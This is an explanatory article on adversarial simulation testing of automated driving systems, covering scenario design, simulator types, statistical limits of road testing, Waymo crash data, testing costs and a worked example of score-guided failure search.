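# Adversarial test scenarios for self-driving systems and the case for testing safety in simulation

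## Driving systems, scenarios and simulators

Adversarial testing tries to find out how a self-driving car fails before it fails on a road. An algorithm designs a traffic situation in a simulation, the car's software drives through it, and the algorithm uses the outcome to design a harder one. Developers use simulation because a simulated crash hurts nobody, and because proving safety by road driving alone would take an impractical number of miles. The results are reliable only to the extent that the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

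The software and sensors under test make up an automated driving system, or driving system for short. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, defines it as hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis under stated conditions. That task includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. A cruise control that relies on a human to watch the road therefore does not meet the definition.

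The stated conditions are called the operational design domain. They cover the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and places in which the system is meant to work. The domain can be wide or very narrow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the European Commission's earlier rules, kept this definition and added requirements for automated valet parking, where the car drives itself around a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. Testers need to know the domain before they start because it limits which situations are worth simulating, a point that *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) makes about test design in general. For example, skidding on an icy motorway would not count as a failure for a system that only parks cars in a garage.

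### The chain from sensors to steering

When a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian near the kerb may step out, its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw readings. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, including the pedestrian, with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed for the car, and control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error at any stage can cause a crash. Perception software may miss the pedestrian, or it may detect the pedestrian correctly but the planning software may leave too small a margin.

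Engineers traditionally built these links as separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module can score well on detecting objects and still not supply what the planner needs. "End-to-end" systems are a response to this problem, though the term is now used loosely. The early ones went straight from a camera image to a steering command. Many current ones still have recognisable parts for perception and planning, but their developers train the parts together to improve the final driving behaviour. Testers can feed simulated data into a modular system at the well-defined interfaces between modules, while an end-to-end system may offer only one obvious point to do so, at the sensors.

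### What a scenario contains

A scene is a snapshot of the road and everything on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. The ego vehicle is the one the driving system controls. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) splits a scenario into three parts: the static environment (road shape, signs, lights), the initial conditions of everything that moves, and how the moving things other than the ego vehicle then behave. The list leaves out the ego vehicle's own behaviour because the test is meant to reveal it.

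Scenarios can also be described at three levels of detail, which *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) adopts from earlier work. A functional scenario is written in plain language, such as "A pedestrian crosses in front of an approaching car." A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a car speed between 5 and 15 metres per second and a walking speed between 0.5 and 2.5, with probabilities where they are known. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and only this kind can run in a simulator. Much of adversarial testing consists of choosing concrete scenarios from a logical one, which contains far too many to test them all.

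In a well-studied crosswalk scenario from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the ego vehicle drives on a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic and a target speed of 25 miles per hour, about 11 metres per second. In the basic variant, one pedestrian starts two metres from the middle of the near lane, roughly at the kerb, and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane in 1.4 seconds, during which the car covers about 16 metres. A second variant moves the pedestrian two metres further back, and a third adds another pedestrian coming from the opposite side.

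The starting positions are fixed within each variant. At each time step, the adversary, the algorithm that tries to cause a collision, chooses six numbers for each pedestrian: the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed in those same two directions. A collision can therefore result from a pedestrian lunging into the road, a bad sensor reading, or both.

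The test uses simple driving software, a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which is a standard formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. Koren and colleagues altered it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead. Because someone crossing has almost no speed along the road, the formula brings the ego vehicle to a stop. The modified model ignores anyone who has not yet left the kerb. Koren and colleagues state that this makes it unsafe, and their adversary exploited the weakness. Having a known weakness was useful because the aim was to test the testing method.

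### Where the simulator connects

That crosswalk simulator works without images. It adds errors to the pedestrian's position and speed, smooths the readings with a small filter, and passes them to the driving model. In this approach, called planner-level simulation, the simulator takes the place of the perception system and gives the planner a list of objects. The simulator is fast, and each part is replaceable, so a tester can run the same scenarios with a different driving model or sensor model. However, it does not test perception. Random errors in position can stand in for a slightly inaccurate sensor, but they do not represent well a camera that fails to pick out a dark coat against a dark hedge.

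To test the whole chain, a simulator has to produce what the sensors would have recorded. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, give a recent example of such sensor-level simulation. They begin with a recorded drive and rebuild the street as a three-dimensional model made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour (a technique known as Gaussian splatting). The test then runs as a loop:

1. From the ego vehicle's current position, the simulator renders camera images and lidar returns.
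2. The unmodified driving software receives them and outputs a planned path.
3. The simulator moves the ego vehicle along that path.
4. The other road users respond to its new position, and the simulator renders the next set of sensor data from there.

Rendering is the weak point. The recording shows the street only from the recording car's path, so the simulator has to fill in more as the ego vehicle moves further from that path. Li and colleagues measured the effect by testing how well the driving software still detected objects. Up to three metres to the side of the path, UniAD, a widely used end-to-end research system, kept at least 94 per cent of the detection accuracy it had on images rendered from the path. But its detection score on those on-path images was already about 30 per cent lower than on real photographs (0.265 against 0.380).

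The main alternative to reconstruction is generating the sensor data with a trained model. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced a model that produces matching camera and lidar data for events its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The model can also replay a past drive along a different route. Waymo argues that reconstructions break down visually when the new route differs too much from the original. Li and colleagues object that generative simulators invent things and lose consistency over space and time. Each side is promoting its own tool, and Waymo's announcement offers example drives but no measurements, so it does not establish which approach is better.

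A third option is to test more than the planner without generating images. *FlowSim* (2026) presents a simulator that predicts the internal representation an end-to-end system would have formed from the next images, and passes it directly to the system's later stages. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. The obvious worry is that perception mistakes will appear only if the predictor has learned to reproduce them.

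A test also doesn't have to simulate everything. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviews 235 studies and finds that only 48 simulate the scene, the sensing and the control of the vehicle together. The others use something else for at least one of the three, such as recorded sensor data or a real vehicle's brakes and steering.

### Replay and closed loop

Recordings of real traffic are the easiest source of scenarios, and the simplest way to use one is to play it back. Suppose a human driver approached a crosswalk with another car following behind. The human braked late, and so did the driver behind. In the simulator, the driving system takes the human's place, notices the pedestrian sooner and brakes a second earlier. The car behind keeps to its recorded speed and runs into the back of the ego vehicle. The driving system did nothing wrong, and a real driver behind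 it would very probably have slowed down.

In closed-loop simulation, the driving system's actions change what happens next. If the ego vehicle brakes early, the car behind brakes too, and a pedestrian may see the gap and start to cross. In an open-loop test, everyone follows the recording, including the ego vehicle. The software receives the recorded sensor data and the tester compares its plan with what the human driver did, but a bad plan has no consequences. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses a half-way arrangement in which the ego vehicle moves freely and gets freshly simulated sensor data, while everyone else follows the recording. This arrangement produces the phantom crash from behind, because the car behind can't react when the ego vehicle brakes.

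Li and colleagues ran four driving systems through 656 episodes twice, once with replayed vehicles and once with vehicles that could react. Collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault fell from 195 with replayed vehicles to 9 with reactive ones. Of the 195, 98 per cent were rear-end collisions and only 6 per cent followed hard braking by the ego vehicle, so in most cases the ego vehicle was hit just because it was somewhere the recorded human had not been.

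The reactive cars keep to their recorded path and speed until something blocks them, and then a car-following formula makes them brake. Real drivers are sometimes distracted, so part of the drop from 195 to 9 comes from the formula, and Li and colleagues say that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. Their rule for assigning fault is also crude, because the ego vehicle is never to blame if it was stationary or if a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, an increase that chance could explain. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their abstract that replay under-counts these collisions, which the data do not establish. The evidence for the finding about phantom crashes is much stronger.

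Some researchers still reasonably defend replay because the model that generates reactive traffic can be wrong. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a system with reactive traffic but evaluates it with replay, so that errors in the traffic model do not affect the score and other researchers can reproduce the test exactly. Replay works for comparing systems under fixed conditions but not for adversarial testing, where the adversary has to change what other road users do and then find out how the driving system responds.

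### Three questions for a test programme

The adversary should look for different things depending on what the tester wants to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three questions and puts them in a common notation. The adversary acts on the simulated world through disturbances, such as sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather (examples from the Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the survey). Let $x$ be the whole sequence of disturbances in one run and $f(x)$ everything that then happens in the simulator. The tester states a safety property, for instance that the car never touches the pedestrian, and any run that violates it is a failure. The tester can treat the driving system as a black box, without looking inside it, which is often the only practical choice for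 a large neural network.

Falsification tests whether the system can fail at all by searching for any $x$ for which $f(x)$ violates the safety property. One example is enough, and its probability doesn't matter. A failure involving a pedestrian who runs into the road faster than almost anyone does still counts, provided the simulator allows it. A search that finds no failure adds some confidence, but a black-box search cannot try everything, so it cannot prove that no failure exists.

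To find the most likely failure, the tester needs a model $p(x)$ of how probable each sequence of disturbances $x$ is in the real environment, based on data or expert judgement. The search then looks for the sequence with the highest $p(x)$ among those that end in failure. It favours a failure where a pedestrian walks a little faster than usual over one where the pedestrian sprints, and the result gives engineers a sensible place to start repairs.

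How often will the system fail? Here the tester wants the total probability of all the failures together:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \text{ violates the safety property}\}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one for a run that fails and zero for a run that does not, so the formula gives the probability that a run drawn from $p(x)$ fails. The most likely failure may account for only a small part of this total. For example, if the most likely way of hitting the pedestrian has a chance of one in a million per approach, and ten thousand other ways each have a chance of one in ten million, the car hits someone about once in a thousand approaches.

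*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that shares three authors with the survey, still treats falsification and the estimation of failure probability as separate tasks. The two tasks place very different demands on $p(x)$. In the crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian on average keeps a steady course, with accelerations scattered around zero in a bell curve whose width they chose themselves, and they left a more realistic pedestrian model to future work. An engineer can still study a collision found under that assumption, but a crash rate calculated from it would apply only to pedestrians who move that way.

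## Why developers test in simulation: road miles, cost and danger

The most direct way to learn how a driving system copes with real pedestrians is to drive it among them. Developers do this, but they run far more of their tests in simulation. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Proving on the road that a driving system is safe takes more miles than a developer can drive before release.
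2. A simulated run costs less than the same run with a real car.
3. A simulator can stage dangerous situations without hurting anyone.
4. A simulated result counts only if the scenarios and the simulator are representative, which means that they match what the vehicle will meet in its operational design domain.

Road tests also have to be representative, but test cars encounter only the traffic of the places, seasons and hours in which they drive.

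### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Their benchmark was the American traffic death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

They began with the easiest case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Suppose a driving system fails with probability $F$ in each mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is then $(1-F)^n$. If that chance is only 5 per cent and the fleet nevertheless has a clean record, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below $F$. For any confidence level $C$, the miles needed are

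$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{F}$$

With $C = 0.95$ the numerator is almost exactly 3, and dividing by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ gives about 275 million miles. Americans drive about 92 million miles per death, so the fleet has to cover three times that distance without a death. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. At a confidence level of 50 per cent, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

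A test record with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, the tester has to observe $(1.96/0.20)^2 \approx 96$ failures, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for that confidence level. At the rate of road deaths with human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for two more common outcomes. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour.

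| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
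| Rate 20 per cent better than the human rate | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The mileages in the bottom row give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. With 5 billion miles, a test for deaths would miss it half the time. A smaller improvement, such as a 5 per cent reduction in deaths, would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years, to detect. Kalra and Paddock regard even these figures as optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the фleet's benchmark would change during the test.

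The first premise looks very strong for deaths but weaker for ordinary crashes, because a hundred cars with a clean record could show within a month or two that they crash no more often than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and listed simulation among the methods that could supplement road tests, though they did not think it would remove the uncertainty.

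### What 271 million driverless miles have settled

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode over six years. Google's project later became Waymo, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, put the company's driverless total at more than 200 million miles. Waymo's safety page gives a more exact total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total for the end of March, added up from the cities Waymo listed, was 220.6 million. The fleet was therefore driving about 3.9 million miles a week, close to Waymo's own figure of "over 4 million". At that rate, it takes less than three days to drive as far as Google's test cars did in six years.

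At this pace a fleet would drive 275 million miles in 16 months, compared with 12.5 years for the fleet that Kalra and Paddock imagined. Estimating a human-level death rate to within 20 per cent would still take about 43 years, and showing a 20 per cent improvement would take about 56 years.

Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes is much larger than 20 per cent, and larger differences take fewer miles to detect. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. The last figure is based on only about 3 crashes, but human drivers would have been expected to have about 58, and chance would hardly ever produce so large a gap.

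Waymo chose the benchmark itself. It takes police records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. Because the benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, it is suitable for judging whether the cars improve on today's traffic, but not how they compare with a sober, attentive driver.

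An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. IIHS examined crash reports that companies had filed between 2021 and 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists the overall crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. IIHS could not calculate a rate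 for any other company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

Together these studies are convincing evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in the cities where they operate. The reduction varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below it. There were 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference too small to be conclusive.

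Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. Its total is very near the 275-million-mile threshold, but that threshold applies to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo includes fatal crashes in its "serious injury or worse" category without counting them separately.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its driving system in place of one of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driving system would make, because crashes caused by human drivers don't include any.

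### Evidence that comes after release

A driving system has no crash record when its developer must decide whether to release it. Waymo bases that decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The crash comparison comes later, as a check on the process. Waymo's mileage does not solve Kalra and Paddock's problem of how to prove safety before release, because the company collected those miles by carrying passengers on public streets.

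The software also changes while the miles add up. Waymo pools crashes from all its driverless miles, whatever software or hardware the cars were using, because it says smaller groups would weaken the statistics. Pooling makes sense for measuring the service's overall effect, but the pooled figures are a poor measure of the newest version's safety. Suppose a new release stays on the road for four weeks and drives 15.6 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of serious-injury crashes is about 0.17. If the update doubled that rate, the expected number would be 0.34, and the most likely count in both cases would be zero. A doubling of all injury crashes, from about 10 to about 21, would probably be visible, but only after the extra people had been hurt.

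*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways on 11 November, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a second incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The department cited repeated incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then paused its freeway service in every market. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the company's second freeway halt in California in 2026.

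Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed this fault, because it leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison, and because the incidents at the construction site involved no collision or injury. Testers can, however, build a closed lane with cones and work vehicles in a simulator and vary it thousands of times before release. Waymo may well have done so, but the public accounts don't show whether its simulations missed the fault or never included the right closures.

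### The case against staging danger on public roads

To find out how late a pedestrian can step out from behind a van and still be safe, a tester has to repeat the situation with less and less time to spare. The most informative runs are those near the point where the car no longer stops in time. On a public road, a person would have to step out in front of the car, and drivers behind it who had not agreed to take part would have to cope with its emergency braking. Adversarial tests are even harder to justify there because they are designed to cause failures, which may injure someone.

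Kalra and Paddock require 96 failures to estimate a death rate, which means 96 deaths. No one proposes to run such a test deliberately, but a programme that relied on road mileage alone would have to wait for those deaths to happen before it could make the estimate.

A human safety driver reduces the risk but does not remove it. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a four-lane road. Autocar Professional reports that the car had misidentified her and her bicycle, and that the safety driver saw her too late. If both the software and the safety driver can fail in ordinary traffic, there is a strong reason not to make that traffic more dangerous on purpose.

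Closed test tracks are a partial alternative. Testers can send a dummy into a car's path or surround a real car with simulated traffic. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes the second method at the University of Michigan, where virtual vehicles make dangerous manoeuvres around a real test vehicle. A collision with a virtual vehicle hurts nobody, and the test still uses the car's real brakes, tyres and steering. But it requires a car and a track, and runs no faster than real time.

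There is a serious argument against delaying self-driving cars for more testing. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model by Kalra and David Groves that compares 500 scenarios for introducing and improving the cars. They found that putting the cars on the road sooner, so that they improve sooner, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. Waymo cites this research to argue against waiting for perfect technology. If Kalra and Groves are right, a regulator who keeps demanding more testing may cause more deaths.

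That is an argument for releasing a system once it is somewhat safer than human drivers. It does not support staging dangerous encounters in public traffic when a simulator or a track can provide the same information. It also depends on knowing that the system is that safe, and Kalra and Paddock found it impractical to establish this for deaths by driving. Better simulation would help both sides of the dispute, since it could shorten the wait and reduce the risk.

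Regulators can gradually expose the public to a system whose safety is uncertain. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service without one. Each stage limits conditions such as fleet size, area, operating hours and weather. An operator advances by meeting standards for collisions, unplanned stops, obstruction of emergency crews and other measures. The framework limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect, but it still relies on driving on public roads to reveal the fault.

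### What a simulated test costs

The second premise is hard to check because developers keep their costs private. No reliable figure for the cost of a road-test mile or a simulated mile appears to be public. The U.S. Department of Transportation puts the cost of a four-month driverless shuttle trial in Minnesota at $200,000 but gives no cost per mile. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimates that a research vehicle could cost up to $250,000 before parking, insurance and maintenance.

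*Towards Fully Intelligent Transportation through Infrastructure-Vehicle Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2021) prices a physical test at $180 an hour per vehicle and a simulation server at $8.50 an hour. The server runs four simulations at once, so an hour of simulated driving costs about $2.13, roughly 1/85 of the cost of an hour on the road.

The paper claims a 250-fold cost reduction, which is hard to reconcile with its own prices. The figure seems to come from multiplying the ratio of the hourly prices, about 21, by a 12-fold gain in the distance covered per day. That gain combines a factor of four from parallel runs with a factor of three from the server's longer working day. But the server costs money for every hour it runs, so longer hours finish the testing sooner without making each mile cheaper. Leaving out the factor of three gives a more defensible ratio of about 85, based on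 one group's operations several years ago.

At an average of 25 miles per hour, these prices come to $7.20 per road mile and 8.5 cents per simulated mile. Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would cost about $63 billion on the road and $750 million in simulation. Large developers presumably pay much less than 8.5 cents, because Waymo refers to tens of billions of simulated miles, and even ten billion would cost $850 million at that price.

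Computing is only one part of the bill. A fuller account is

$$\text{Cost} = B + V + Nc + Kt$$

where $B$ is the cost of building the simulator and $V$ the cost of validating it, that is, of checking it against reality. $N$ is the number of runs and $c$ the price of each. $K$ is the number of failures that the simulator reports, and $t$ is the cost of the engineers' time to investigate one.

In the example below, a developer tests a million dangerous encounters of 30 seconds each. All the figures are illustrative except the price per run, which is calculated from the 2021 server price.

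| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the simulator | Once | $5,000,000 |
| Validating it | Once | $2,000,000 |
| Runs | 1,000,000 at 1.8 cents | $18,000 |
| Engineers' time | 10,000 reported failures, 2 hours each at $100 an hour | $2,000,000 |
| Total | | about $9 million |

The same number of driving hours on ordinary roads, about 8,300, would cost only $1.5 million. The simulator looks expensive by that comparison, but very few of those road hours would contain a dangerous encounter. Spending the full $9 million on the road would buy about 1.25 million miles, and a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have two or three reported crashes in that distance. (It would also produce near misses and other useful data, so the crashes understate what the road would teach.)

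Staging the encounters on a closed track is a fairer comparison. If each takes 15 minutes to run and reset, at $180 an hour, a million of them cost $45 million, or $47 million with the same amount of investigation. One car would need more than 28 years of continuous work to complete them. Simulation is about five times cheaper in this example. The ratios of 85 and 250 are much larger because they compare only the price of a run, and runs are the smallest part of the cost of simulation.

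### When the saving shrinks

A developer who needs few runs may save nothing by using a simulator. At the same illustrative prices, it takes about 156,000 encounters to recover the $7 million spent on building and validating the simulator, and a system that only parks cars in one garage might never need that many. Most of the saving comes from repeated testing, which developers have to do because, as *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing of automated driving* (2021) points out, a change to the driving system calls for testing again. If ten successive releases each go through the million encounters, simulation costs about $27 million and track testing $470 million. Track testing then costs about seventeen times as much as simulation, compared with five times for a single release, provided that the developer doesn't have to rebuild or revalidate the simulator along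 the way.

The cost of engineers' time can also reduce or erase the savings. An adversary that causes more crashes gives engineers more to investigate, and simulator errors will cause some of those crashes. At $200 each, investigating the 195 collisions in Li and colleagues' replay tests that were not the driving system's fault would cost $39,000 and reveal almost nothing about the system. Automatic filters help, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure, which software engineers call the oracle problem. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists it among the open problems of simulation-based testing, along with realism, computing cost and the complexity of simulators.

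Poor realism is the most damaging flaw in a simulator. If a simulated car brakes better than the real one, engineers may approve a planner that leaves too little room to stop. They may also spend months correcting faults that would never occur on the road, because the simulated pedestrians behave unrealistically. The developer has then paid for the simulator and still has to find the real faults on a track or a road. Spending less on validation saves money at first but makes this outcome more likely.

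Testing can also require so many simulation runs that the total compute is large, even if each run takes little. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) observes that many search methods assume the simulator needs little compute and don't count the compute used to generate test cases. The assumption about the simulator is reasonable for planner-level simulation but less reliable for sensor-level simulation, where each run takes much more compute.

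*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) warns that covering scenarios by brute force can take too many runs to be practical, and that the effort rises with the number of parameters. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes a thousand runs for three parameters and a million for six. At 1.8 cents a run, nine parameters would cost $18 million.

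The crosswalk test by Koren and colleagues uses six numbers per pedestrian at every time step. Even if each number could take only two values, ten steps with one pedestrian would allow about a billion billion sequences, far too many to simulate them all. The 2025 paper describes two common responses to this problem. One is to run many simulations in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing each run needs. The other, which the paper describes as more efficient, is to run fewer simulations by searching for the scenarios with the highest risk.

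## How the driving system's responses steer the search for failures

In adversarial testing, the driving system's behaviour in earlier scenarios determines which scenario to run next. Suppose the car stopped 20 metres short of a pedestrian who stepped out early, and 15 metres short of one who stepped out half a second later. A scenario in which the pedestrian steps out even later then looks worth trying. Ding and colleagues use this feedback to distinguish adversarial methods from methods that only sample recorded traffic or a model of it.

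### The loop

Before the search starts, the tester decides what counts as a failure, which scenarios the adversary may choose, how to score a run and how many runs to pay for. The loop is then:

1. Propose a scenario $x$ from the allowed range. The first few are usually random.
2. Run the driving system in it, in closed loop, and record everything that happens, $f(x)$.
3. Compute a score $c(x)$ from the record. Here a lower score means that the run came closer to failure.
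4. If $f(x)$ violates the safety property, save $x$ as a failure.
5. Use the scores so far to choose the next scenario, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Corso and colleagues describe this as an optimisation problem, finding the $x$ that minimises $c(x)$. Search methods differ mostly in step 5. The score is used only to guide the search, so a badly chosen one wastes runs but cannot make a safe run count as a failure under the safety property in step 4.

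### Scoring a run

The simplest score is a crash flag, which is 0 if the car crashed and 1 if it did not. Until the first crash, every run scores 1, so step 5 has no differences in score to use and the search is no better than guessing.

A graded score also separates the safe runs from one another. The most common one for collisions is the closest distance between the ego vehicle and another road user during the run:

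$$d_{\min}(x) = \min_t \lVert p_{\text{ego}}(t) - p_{\text{other}}(t) \rVert$$

where $p(t)$ is a position at time $t$. Closest distance ignores speed, so creeping past a parked van with a metre to spare scores the same as missing a cyclist by a metre at 50 km/h. Time to collision takes speed into account. For one car following another, Ding and colleagues give it as

$$\text{TTC}(t) = \frac{X_L(t) - X_F(t) - l_L}{v_F(t) - v_L(t)}$$

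where $X$ is position along the road, $v$ is speed, $l_L$ is the length of the leading car, and $L$ and $F$ stand for leader and follower. With 20 metres between the bumpers and speeds of 15 and 10 metres per second, the follower would hit the leader in 4 seconds. The formula applies only while the follower is faster, so a car that tailgates at exactly the leader's speed gets no warning value, however small the gap.

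Many failures are broken rules rather than collisions. Testers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. Each rule then yields a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it. For the rule "always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian", the robustness is

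$$\rho(x) = \min_t \,\bigl(d(t) - 2\bigr)$$

A closest approach of 5 metres gives $+3$, and one of 1.5 metres gives $-0.5$. For a rule that the car must reach its destination within a time limit, a maximum replaces the minimum, because the car needs to be at its destination at only one moment in that period.

Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can be hard to optimise when a rule combines quantities on different scales. For example, a rule might require the car to stay at least 2 metres away and keep below a speed limit. The robustness is the smaller of the two margins. If the margins are 3 metres and 5 km/h, the distance margin sets the score. In metres per second, the same speed margin is 1.4, so it sets the score instead, and the change of units has changed what the search optimises. Rescaling the quantities helps, but the tester has to know their ranges beforehand.

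An early experiment in *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of score can matter. It altered the paths of other vehicles in recorded traffic scenes to make a research driving system plan a collision. The system planned a collision in 8.5 per cent of the unaltered scenes. A search that minimised the closest distance raised this to 13.5 per cent. A search using a score that added up the collision risk along the whole planned path, and rewarded plans that departed from what the human driver had done, raised it to 32 per cent.

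### A search by hand

A made-up version of the crosswalk scenario shows how a graded score guides the search. At time zero, the ego vehicle is 44 metres from the pedestrian's line and travelling at 11 metres per second. The pedestrian leaves the kerb after $s$ seconds and walks at $v$ metres per second. The car's path begins one metre from the kerb. The driving system's fault is that it does not respond to the pedestrian until the pedestrian enters that path. It then brakes hard enough to stop the car in 11 metres. The adversary can choose any $s$ from 0 to 2 seconds and any $v$ from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second.

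The pedestrian enters the car's path at time $s + 1/v$. By then the car has driven $11(s + 1/v)$ metres, and it needs another 11 to stop. It therefore comes to rest short of the pedestrian's line by

$$c(s, v) = 33 - 11s - \frac{11}{v} \text{ metres}$$

A negative value means the car hits the pedestrian. The search changes one number at a time by 0.5 and keeps the change if the score falls.

| Run | Start time (s) | Walking speed (m/s) | Score (m) | Result |
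|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20.2 | Starting point |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 14.7 | Keep the later start |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 16.5 | Reject the faster walk |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | Keep the slower walk |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | Keep the later start |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 | Collision |

In run 6, the car is 5.5 metres away when it starts to brake, and it hits the pedestrian at about 17 miles per hour. A crash flag would have had the same value in runs 1 to 5, so it would have given no reason to try a slower pedestrian rather than a faster one. Just under 5 per cent of the allowed combinations cause a collision, so random guessing would take about 21 runs on average to find one. Six runs instead of 21 is a modest gain, but this problem has only two parameters and its failures are common.

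The collision exposes a real fault because the pedestrian left the kerb when the car was 27.5 metres away, and a system that braked at that moment would have stopped with 16.5 metres to spare. Searches also find crashes that no driving system could have avoided, and testers have to filter these out.

### What the tester can see

The manual search treated the driving system as a black box, so it would work even if the supplier kept the code secret.

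With partial access, often called grey-box testing, the tester also sees some internal signals, such as the planner's error messages, the parts of its code that ran, or the activity inside a neural network. Two runs in which the car stops 5 metres short of a pedestrian can look identical from outside, while the internal signals show that the planner detected the pedestrian late in one and delayed braking in the other.

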